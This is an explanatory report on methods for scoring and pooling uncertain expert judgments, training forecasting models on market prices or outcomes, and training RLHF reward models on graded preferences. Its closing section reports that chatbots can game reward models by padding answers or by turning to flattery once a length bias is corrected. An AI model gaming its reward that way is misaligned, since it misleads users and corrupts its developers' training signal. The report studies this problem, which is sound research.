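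The truth serum does not penalize a sincere mistake that everyone makes. A related method can sometimes correct a mistaken majority by choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. If the group predicted that 75% would answer "yes" but only 65% do, the method chooses "no". This works when an informed minority knows both the right answer and that most people will get it wrong, but it can't help when nobody knows the right answer.

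In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers tell participants that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one experiment, people who really had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. Another group answered the same hypothetical question after being told that honesty paid best, and they said 47%. But any believable promise to reward honesty might have had the same effect, so the result is not good evidence that the scoring formula itself makes people more honest.

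The scores can also be hard to interpret. In an energy forecasting study that Lehmann criticizes, experts scored well for predicting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, badly for 26–50%, and well again for 51% or more, even though the middle prediction cannot be further from the truth than both of the others.

Rewarding people based on their peers' answers can even make them less honest. In a simple repeated game, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. The game favoured the flat fee because finding the truth took no effort. In another experiment, participants could do extra work to get evidence about which of two boxes the researchers had chosen. Those who bet on other participants' answers did more of this work than those without an incentive, but less than those who bet on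 the correct box. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these mechanisms for science, policy or business.

### Surrogate scoring rules

A developer may have a noisy substitute for the outcome, such as a quick laboratory test that is sometimes wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to correct a score for this noise if the error rates are known. Let *y* be the true outcome and *z* the substitute. The false-positive rate e₀ is the probability that z = 1 when y = 0, and the false-negative rate e₁ is the probability that z = 0 when y = 1.

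Write S₁ for the score that the expert's report would receive if y = 1, and S₀ for its score if y = 0. The developer needs a score A to give when z = 1 and a score B to give when z = 0, such that the expected score is correct for either outcome:

(1 − e₁)A + e₁B = S₁

e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = S₀.

Solving these two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule:

A = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

B = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

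For y = 1, the sum to check is (1 − e₁)A + e₁B. The S₀ coefficients in the numerator, −e₁(1 − e₁) and +e₁(1 − e₁), cancel. The S₁ coefficient is (1 − e₀)(1 − e₁) − e₀e₁, which equals 1 − e₀ − e₁ and cancels the denominator, leaving S₁. For y = 0, the S₁ terms cancel in the same way and leave S₀.

For example, the doctor's 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the stand-in has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the surrogate scores are A = 0.604 and B = 0.033. The expected surrogate score is then 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49 if the event happens, and 0.1 × 0.604 + 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.09 if it doesn't.

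The correction makes individual scores noisier. The gap between A and B equals the gap between S₁ and S₀ divided by 1 − e₀ − e₁. If both error rates are 40%, A and B are five times as far apart as S₁ and S₀, so a developer needs many more cases to tell two experts apart. If the error rates add up to 1, the stand-in is unrelated to the outcome and the formula divides by zero.

When there is no laboratory test, Liu and Chen use a randomly chosen peer's answer as the stand-in and estimate its error rates from how often peers agree. Let π be the share of cases in which the event happens. If peers make independent errors at the same rates, then:

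- one peer answers "yes" with probability π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀;
- two peers both answer "yes" with probability π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²;
- three peers all answer "yes" with probability π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The developer can measure all three probabilities and solve for π, e₀ and e₁. The only other thing the developer needs to know is whether the event happens in more or less than half of the cases. Without this information, the same data would also fit a group whose members all reversed their answers.

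### When all the experts share an error

Peer scoring rewards agreement with peers, so experts who all make the same error still get full scores. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would recover with continued treatment, but every doctor on a large panel recognizes the same 15 and misses the same 25. Any one doctor then answers "yes" for 15% of patients, and any two or three doctors all answer "yes" for that same 15%. From these rates, Liu and Chen's equations give a recovery rate of π = 15% and set both error rates to zero, when the real false-negative rate is 25/40, or 62.5%.

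Suppose one more doctor joins the panel and correctly identifies all 40 patients. If everyone states 0% or 100%, the surrogate rule gives this doctor a Brier score of 0.25 and the others scores close to 0, the perfect score. The new doctor would score 0 against the actual outcomes, and the others would score 0.25. A developer who selected doctors by their surrogate scores would therefore exclude the most accurate one.

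Three of these methods rely on an assumption to rule out shared errors. Proxy scoring assumes that the peer estimate is unbiased, and the model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that every forecaster's information is unbiased and independent. Surrogate scoring with peers assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true outcome is known, one expert's answer gives no further information about another's. The Bayesian truth serum does not rule out shared errors, because it is designed only to elicit honest answers.

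None of these assumptions is safe for experts with the same training. Conditional independence would require that, among patients who would have recovered, one neurologist's pessimism about a patient didn't help predict another's. But some of those patients have a sign that neurologists associate with death, so almost any neurologist would be pessimistic about them. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, warn against relying on peer scores when forecasters have discussed the questions, or when the forecasters are computer models with similar methods and training data. The warning also matters for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models.

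Peer scores are better at detecting random error, because an expert who answers carelessly will disagree with the other experts whether or not those experts are right on average.

### Linear and log-odds pools

The simplest pool is the linear pool, a weighted average of the stated probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where the weights add up to 1. A developer who trains on every expert's label separately is already using this pool with equal weights. To use any other pool, the developer has to combine the labels before training.

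The log-odds pool converts each probability to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages those, and converts the average back to a probability. It gives more influence to probabilities near 0 or 1. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the log-odds pool gives 9.1%. A single answer of 0% makes the log-odds pool 0% whatever the other experts say, unless the developer first replaces that answer with a less extreme value.

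Neither pool accounts for whether the experts have the same evidence. Suppose 20% of patients recover, and two doctors each give a particular patient a 40% chance of recovery. Both pools give 40%. If the doctors looked at the same scan and interpreted it the same way, 40% is correct, because the second opinion adds nothing.

But suppose one doctor saw only a brain scan and the other only a blood test, and the two results are independent once we know whether the patient recovers. The base rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 1/4, and 40% corresponds to odds of 2/3. Each doctor's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of

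1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9,

or a probability of 64%. The right answer is higher than either doctor's estimate because each doctor has found a separate reason to be more optimistic than the base rate.

### Extremizing

Averages are often too cautious because experts usually have some separate evidence. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from a starting point. With the base rate as the starting point, the formula is

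pooled log odds = b + a(m − b),

where *b* is the log odds of the base rate, *m* is the experts' average log odds and *a* sets the strength of the correction. In the example, a = 1 gives 40%, which is correct for identical evidence, and a = 2 gives 64%, which is correct for separate evidence. If the evidence partly overlaps, the answer lies in between. For example, a = 1.5 gives 52%.

Wang and colleagues tested a common version of the formula that doubles the average log odds, which moves probabilities away from 50% whatever the base rate. It would turn the two doctors' 40% into 31%, even though both think the patient has a better chance than usual. This version is therefore suitable only when the base rate is about 50%.

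Overestimating how much separate evidence the experts have can be a serious mistake. If ten doctors all say 40% after looking at the same scan, the correct answer is still 40%, but treating their evidence as separate gives 99.98%. Extremizing also magnifies shared bias. Suppose the two doctors do have separate evidence, but each doctor's evidence supports only 30%, and both say 40% because they are too optimistic. The correct combined answer is 42%, but extremizing gives 64%, so a 10-point error by each doctor becomes a 22-point error in the combined answer.

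Wang and colleagues' results on 14 datasets of yes-or-no questions show both the benefit and the risk of extremizing. Four datasets came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, both forecasting tournaments, and seven came from studies at MIT. On the tournament questions, the majority was right at least 86% of the time, and the extremized pool had a lower average error than the linear pool. On the MIT questions, where the majority was right only 58% to 76% of the time, the extremized pool had an average Brier score of 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

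In Asa Palley and Jack Soll's "pivoting" method, experts give their own answers and also predict their peers' average answer, which helps show how much evidence they share. The pooled estimate is twice the experts' average answer minus their average prediction. If experts say 40% on average but expect their peers to say 30%, the result is 50%. The idea is that predictions about peers rely mostly on shared evidence, so the difference between the two averages reflects what experts know privately. Lehmann reports that pivoting improved estimates in artificial tasks that matched its assumptions, but reduced errors in basketball forecasts by only about 1%. On the seven MIT datasets, pivoting had an average Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.205 for the linear pool.

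### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Experts who share evidence or training also tend to make similar errors, which limits how much averaging can reduce them. Suppose each of *k* experts has an error with variance s², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The sum of the errors has variance ks² + k(k − 1)rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/k].

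The term in brackets is the share of a single expert's error variance that remains after averaging. With ten experts and r = 0.3, it is 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37. Averaging *n* independent experts would leave a share of 1/n, so these ten are equivalent to 1/0.37 ≈ 2.7 independent experts. Even an unlimited number of experts with r = 0.3 would be equivalent to only 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 experts | Worth of 10 experts | Worth of 100 experts |
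|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

It can therefore be better to recruit a few experts with different backgrounds than many with the same background. Five experts with a correlation of 0.1 leave a variance share of 0.28, while ten with a correlation of 0.3 leave 0.37. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case, so any constant bias adds to the remaining error.

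A developer needs resolved cases to measure this correlation, because the experts' answers alone do not determine it. The expected squared difference between two experts' answers is 2*s*²(1 − *r*), which is the same for many combinations of *s*² and *r*. Experts with *s* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.3 disagree with one another about as much as experts with *s* = 0.187 and *r* = 0.8. But the average of ten experts has an error variance of 0.0037 in the first case and 0.0287 in the second, nearly eight times as much.

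Copying raises the correlation further. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that someone who copied the typical forecast on every question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, could reach its top 100 within a few months. Each copied answer makes the panel look larger without adding information. Having experts answer separately prevents direct copying but does not remove the effects of shared training.

### Weighting experts by their peer scores

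Developers may want to give more weight to better experts, and Wang and colleagues tested whether peer scores can identify them. Without using any outcomes, they scored every forecaster with each of five peer-scoring methods, including proxy and surrogate scoring. For each question, they kept the answers of the ten highest-scoring forecasters or the top tenth of all forecasters in the dataset, whichever was more. They combined these answers with a linear pool or an extremized log-odds pool.

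The five methods gave similar results, so the table shows only surrogate scoring. The figures are average Brier scores, and are half the size of those Wang and colleagues report because their version of the score runs from 0 to 2.

| Datasets | Linear pool, everyone | Extremized pool, everyone | Linear pool, selected forecasters | Extremized pool, selected forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
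| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| MIT (7) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.166 | 0.206 |
| All 14 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.112 | 0.128 |

Selecting forecasters by peer score and averaging their answers gave the best overall result. Depending on the scoring method, this approach was significantly better than averaging everyone's answers on eight to ten of the 14 datasets, and significantly worse on one. Selection helped less in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because its forecasters answered fewer questions, which makes their peer scores less reliable.

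The forecasting tournaments involved hundreds or thousands of people with varied backgrounds, unlike most expert panels. One of the MIT datasets is closer to a medical panel, with 25 dermatologists judging whether skin lesions in photographs were malignant. Selection made almost no difference there, with the five methods scoring between 0.215 and 0.226 and the average of everyone scoring 0.221. Keeping ten of 25 people also leaves little room for improvement. In another MIT dataset, with 20 people, all five selected groups did worse than both the full group and always answering 50%.

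The experts also need to judge comparable cases. Sempere and Lawsen show that people can improve their average Brier score by avoiding uncertain questions. An expert with an average of 0.16 can expect a worse average after judging any case with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Developers can prevent experts from selecting easier cases by assigning cases at random.

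When a few outcomes are available, a developer can apply proper scoring to the resolved questions and proxy scoring to the rest, as in a method by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues that Lehmann describes. In two past tournaments, the combined score predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their record on resolved questions alone. The advantage shrank as more questions resolved, and the proxy scores were much more informative in one tournament than in the other.

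### The replication markets

A large practical use of surrogate scores began in 2019, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to estimate how reliable published social science is. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the programme's forecasting teams, which asked people to forecast whether each of more than 6,000 research claims would hold up if other scientists repeated the study. The programme planned only about 250 repeat studies, and their results would take about a year to arrive.

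Earlier evidence suggested that forecasters could do this task. Prediction markets had covered 104 studies that other scientists then repeated, and the markets correctly predicted 73% of the results. Surveys of the same research communities were somewhat less accurate.

In the new programme, participants first answered surveys about the claims and then traded on them in markets. Liu and colleagues awarded monthly survey prizes using surrogate scores, so participants did not have to wait for outcomes. They report that participation increased after the prizes began. They also gave more weight to people with better surrogate scores when combining the survey answers, and found that the results correlated strongly with the market prices.

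That correlation does not show that the weights made the forecasts more accurate. The surveys and markets drew on the same pool of participants, so a belief most of them shared would have affected both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, without outcomes, they could not tell whether they had found the best forecasters.

A proposed "decision market" pays traders for accuracy using only a small random sample of outcomes. Each study has a known chance of being repeated, and the market pays traders only for the studies that scientists repeat. It divides each payment by that study's chance of selection, so a 5% chance multiplies the payment by 20. Traders can then expect the same payment as if scientists repeated every study, and their payment depends on the result instead of on other people's opinions. The method requires every case to have some chance of resolving.

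## Training forecasting models on prices, outcomes or both

Event forecasting allows a direct comparison between training on judgments and training on outcomes. A question such as whether a ceasefire will hold until July has a market price today and an outcome later, and a developer can train on either. In an early example, Andy Zou and colleagues used human crowd forecasts as training targets with Autocast, a set of forecasting questions they released in 2022.

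More recent projects mostly use reinforcement learning. A language model writes out its reasoning and a probability. A formula then computes a reward by comparing the probability with the market price or the actual outcome, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

### A simulation with known probabilities

In the University of Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first compared the two targets in a simulation. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a hidden probability, so an answer of 62 stood for a 62% chance. Levy then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) in three ways. In the first, the reward for that problem depended on how close the model came to 62. In the second, it depended on a single random draw, which was 100 with a probability of 62% and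 0 otherwise. In the third, the model was rewarded only for using the right answer format.

| What the reward depended on | Share of problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The hidden probability | 0.75 |
| One random draw | 0.65 ± 0.025 |
| Format only | about 0.675 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose an event's hidden probability is 62%, and the model is scored against an outcome drawn from that probability. When the event happens, the outcome is recorded as 100, so an answer of 90 scores better than the correct answer of 62. Using the hidden probability itself as the target avoids this problem because 62 then always scores best.

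Levy concludes that training on random draws usually does more harm than good. It did worse than training on the probability by four standard deviations, which is convincing, but it did worse than the format-only model by only one, which could be chance. The simulation also favours the probability target because the model can calculate the exact probability from the problem, which no forecaster can do for a real event. Only exact answers counted as correct, although answering 60 instead of 62 would add just 0.0004 to a forecaster's expected Brier score.

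### Training on Polymarket prices

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so Levy used market prices instead. The data were the 512 yes-or-no markets with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. Each question came with a short news summary written by another AI system. The reward was the negative cross-entropy between the market price and the model's forecast. Each model saw every question once, and its forecasts on the last 128 questions were the test. The table gives the average cross-entropy with the market price, where lower is better.

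| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | – |

After two to three hours of training on a single processor, even the smallest model came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given the same summaries. After training, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Levy suggests that the summaries limited them all. When one summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had collapsed, a trained model gave a 100% chance that it would break, while the market price was below 1%.

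The main limitation is that Levy measured success against prices, not outcomes. The results show that the models learned to predict market prices, but they don't show how often the events happened. They also don't show exactly how close the models came to the prices, because the lowest possible cross-entropy depends on the prices. Copying a price exactly gives a cross-entropy of 0.325 when the price is 10% and 0.693 when it is 50%.

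The comparison model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also old, dating from 2024. It improved more than the trained models did when Levy supplied longer summaries. Each model size had only two training runs, and the results for the largest size varied widely.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries in the two settings contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of these were in the setting shown in the table. Even if all four belonged to the 128 test questions, they could change a model's average by at most 0.16, less than the trained models' advantage of 0.2 to 0.3.

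### Training on outcomes alone

Levy also tried training on outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting websites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up only old versions of Wikipedia articles, which kept them from seeing later news. They ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributed this to single outcomes being too noisy for training at this scale.

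Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *Future-as-Label*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 resolved questions, using the logarithmic score as the reward and no human probabilities. On 293 Metaculus questions from a later period, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training had a Brier score of 0.211.

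The training labels still relied on some judgment, because another AI system read later news to decide whether each event had happened. That is usually much easier than forecasting the event, and the system discarded questions it could not settle confidently. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also report no human forecasts for the 293 questions. The untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, so a large improvement does not by itself show that the trained model was a strong forecaster.

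An earlier paper from the same company, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), does include a human benchmark, the market price. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 when they combined seven of its forecasts for each question, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market price. Training on outcomes therefore closed less than half of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

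Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, got a weaker result from 2,113 Polymarket questions. They let the model search the web during training but hid the market price. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but its Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The market scored 0.189. These questions were unusually hard because they kept only those with a price between 10% and 90%. None of the four larger commercial models they tested did better than the trained one.

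When similar situations recur often, developers can average their outcomes before training. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model for matching the game's result failed. They then rewarded it for matching how often teams in similar past situations had won, and kept the training from altering its written reasoning. The model became as well calibrated as the betting market without any human judgments as labels. This method needs many past cases, so it is better suited to forecasting football games than ceasefires.

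### How reward normalization causes overconfidence

A detail of the training algorithm may explain part of the difference between Levy's results and those in *Future-as-Label*. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes are uncertain.

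Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and the model answers 60%, 70% and 80% to the same question. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the three answers earn −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04 if the event happens, and −0.36, −0.49 and −0.64 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.05 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the benefit of a high answer when the event happens more than twice as much as it magnifies the penalty when it doesn't. The table shows how strongly training reinforces each answer on average.

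| Answer | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Division makes training favour an answer of 80% instead of the correct 70%. As the answers rise, the two standard deviations move further apart, which pushes the answers higher still.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this on artificial questions with known probabilities. With division, the model learned to forecast 1% for every type of event with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every type above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without division. The pattern was the same when a language model predicted the results of gene experiments, with an error of 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the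 problem. In the 2025 Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with division, compared with 7.9% without it.

A price target avoids this bias because the reward for a given forecast does not depend on how the event turns out. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then changes the strength of the training signal but not which answer scores best. Normalization therefore put the outcome-trained models in Levy's experiments at a disadvantage compared with the price-trained ones. Levy acknowledges in a 2026 note that the thesis did not apply Bereket and Leskovec's finding and that this weakens its results on outcomes. The simulation cannot separate the effects of noisy outcomes and normalization on the gap between 0.75 and 0.65.

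Levy's outcome-trained models may have answered 50% to everything because old Wikipedia articles contained little information about the questions. A model that has learned nothing useful can limit its loss by answering 50%. Normalization does not easily explain the result, since it usually pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

*Future-as-Label* differs from Levy's experiments in several ways. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by its standard deviation, used a model at least twice as large, supplied news articles, and had thousands of training questions, so the noise in outcomes could average out. A fairer test would train one model on prices and an identical one on outcomes, using the same questions and not dividing by the standard deviation, and score both against later outcomes.

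### What a model can learn from prices

Training a model only on prices doesn't reward it for being more accurate than they are, because its loss is lowest when it predicts the average price for questions with the same inputs. If events priced at 60% happen half the time, the model learns to predict 60%. It may improve on individual prices, especially in markets with few traders, by smoothing out random error, as a model of an expert's judgments does. But it also learns the errors that traders share, and its inputs often contain less information than traders have.

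A model trained on outcomes can learn information that market prices don't reflect. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question, on whichever side was underpriced by the model's forecast. After subtracting one cent per trade for costs, this strategy would have made $52 on 1,265 questions, or about 4 cents per question. The model was much less accurate than the market on average, but its disagreements with the market seem to have contained some useful information.

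Prices are available immediately, so a developer can train a model on questions that are still open. The model cannot already know the answers, and it can use current news without finding them there. A model that has learned to match prices can also forecast events for which no market exists.

Prices in busy markets may need no correction before training. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) examines Polymarket prices just before professional basketball games and finds a calibration error of 0.027. Adjusting the prices using data from earlier games made the forecasts slightly worse. Basketball games are frequent and attract many bets, so prices for rare political events may be less reliable.

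*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a later market price as the label for an earlier forecast when a question is slow to resolve. Suppose that in December a rocket has a 50% chance of reaching orbit by June, and that a test in February is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. If the market is accurate, the price after the test and the outcome both average 50%, but the price has a variance of 0.09 and the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The later price is therefore a less noisy label, and it is available four months sooner. It also includes information that traders did not have in December, so a model trained on later prices could learn to correct some errors in December prices. The model would still inherit any bias that remains in February prices.

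Lee and colleagues suggest that when there is no market, an AI system's own later forecasts could serve the same purpose, including for questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT improved English teaching. This only helps if the system learns something relevant between the two forecasts. If it makes the same error in both, the label will contain that error.

### Mixing prices and outcomes

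The simplest way to train on both outcomes and prices is to reward the model for predicting the outcome and add a penalty for departing from the price. If both parts use a logarithmic score or both use a Brier score, the best forecast is a weighted average of the outcome's true probability and the price, as in knowledge distillation. The penalty keeps a model with little data from making extreme forecasts, but if its weight is fixed, part of any error in the price remains in the forecast.

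Lee and colleagues describe another way to base the reward on the price, which Danny Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. A forecast counts as correct if it is within 15 percentage points of the price, on the side of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% is correct. This prevents a single outcome from pulling the model all the way to 100%, but it can make forecasts too extreme. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 80%, and the model's forecasts are spread evenly around the price. The forecasts that count as correct average 87.5% when the event happens and 72.5% when it doesn't. Since the event happens 80% of the time, their overall average is 84.5%, so training on them would push the model 4.5 points above an accurate price.

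In GRPO, rewarding a model for the amount by which its Brier score beats the market's gives it no more incentive to find errors in the price than rewarding its Brier score alone. The market's score on a question is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward.

The right weight for the price depends on the market. Lee and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for departing from the price when a market has few participants, and Halawi's group left such markets out. Levy chose the markets with the most trading. Trading volume is only a rough guide to accuracy, though, because many traders can share the same mistaken belief. With enough resolved questions, a developer can group markets by volume and subject, measure how accurate prices were in each group, and set the weights accordingly.

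Developers can also give the model the price as an input and train it on outcomes, so that it can learn when to follow the market price and when to adjust it. In practice, models mostly copy the price. When Afifi and colleagues included the price in the input, the models' Brier scores fell between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, a larger effect than any that training produced. In an evaluation, a model given the price may look like a good forecaster when it has only learned to repeat the price.

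### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals finished above every AI system. The choice of systems also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

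Other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a Metaculus tournament that was also open to people.

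The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the public's median forecast had already dropped from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd within a year.

Market prices are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price for questions taken from markets. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found none that beat those prices after allowing for the number of comparisons. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

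AI systems do worse without current information. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about events without letting them search the web. The models were less accurate than the market, even when compared with prices from the date each model's training data ended. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, also gave models only the question. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the share of events that happened.

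For public events with plenty of news coverage, forecasts from ordinary members of the public are now likely to be worse labels than those from a leading AI system. Pooled forecasts from top professionals and prices from busy markets are still good labels and can help train a weaker model. A model that is already as accurate as these sources gains less from them and needs outcomes to improve much further. Developers who want an independent human opinion should also check where a crowd forecast comes from, since AI systems now take part in forecasting tournaments and some of them rely on market prices.

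These comparisons cover only questions with known outcomes, so they do not show whether an AI system would estimate a comatose patient's chance of recovery better than a neurologist would.

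## Training reward models on uncertain preferences

No later event will show which of two chatbot answers to a prompt was better, so developers ask annotators to compare them. They train a reward model on the annotators' choices to give each answer a score, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually record each comparison as a hard label, with 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other. But annotators disagree about many pairs and find others nearly equal, and a hard label omits this information.

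Here, the true probability that answer A is better means the share of some defined group of people who would choose it.

### From preference probabilities to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, and d is the gap r_A − r_B, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

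σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Let *z* be the label, the probability that A is better. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy:

L(d) = −[z ln σ(d) + (1 − z) ln(1 − σ(d))].

Its derivative is σ(d) − z, which is zero when σ(d) = z. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln(z / (1 − z)),

so the best gap between the two scores is the log odds of the label. A label of 50% gives a gap of 0, 75% gives 1.10, and 90% gives 2.20. For a hard label of 1, no finite gap is best, because a larger one always lowers the loss. Other pairs in the data, or an early end to training, have to limit it.

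A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot fit the gap between each pair of answers separately. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Each preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.10, so A scores 2.20 above C, and the model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no set of scores fits all three labels, and training produces scores that only approximate them.

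### What biased labels do to the scores

Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A, but annotators tend to exaggerate and give a probability of 90%. The gap is then 2.20 instead of 1.10. If annotators double the log odds of every preference like this, every gap doubles and the ranking of the answers stays the same.

The exaggeration still affects the chatbot. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. In theory, the best chatbot under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(score/β). If A and B were equally likely before training and β = 1, a score gap of 1.10 makes A three times as likely as B, and a gap of 2.20 makes it nine times as likely. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who notices the problem can correct it by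 doubling β.

That correction is not enough if the developer adds up scores from two reward models. Suppose an answer leads another by 1.10 on helpfulness and trails it by 1.50 on safety. It loses by 0.40 overall, but if exaggerated labels double its helpfulness lead, it wins by 0.70. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing each score with ln σ(score − reference), where the reference is the score of a chosen comparison answer. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 50% to 75% then adds 0.41, and raising it from 75% to 90% adds 0.18, although each step adds 1.10 to the original score. No answer can exceed the reference by more than 0.69 after this change, which limits how much an exaggerated label can contribute.

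A bias linked to some feature of the answers is more harmful, because it can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both carefully, which is log odds of 0.41 in its favor. If annotators' liking for length adds 1.0 to the log odds of the longer answer, they give the shorter one only a 36% chance of being better, and the reward model ranks it second whatever the value of β.

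The chatbot can also exploit such a bias by changing how it writes. If every extra 100 words add 0.2 to an answer's score, an extra 500 words add 1.0, as much as a quality difference that 73% of people would notice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that annotators choose longer answers disproportionately often, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Correcting a single bias can "redirect optimization pressure", in the words of the paper's subtitle. A reward model usually relies on several such features, so a chatbot that can no longer raise its score through length may start to do so through flattery.

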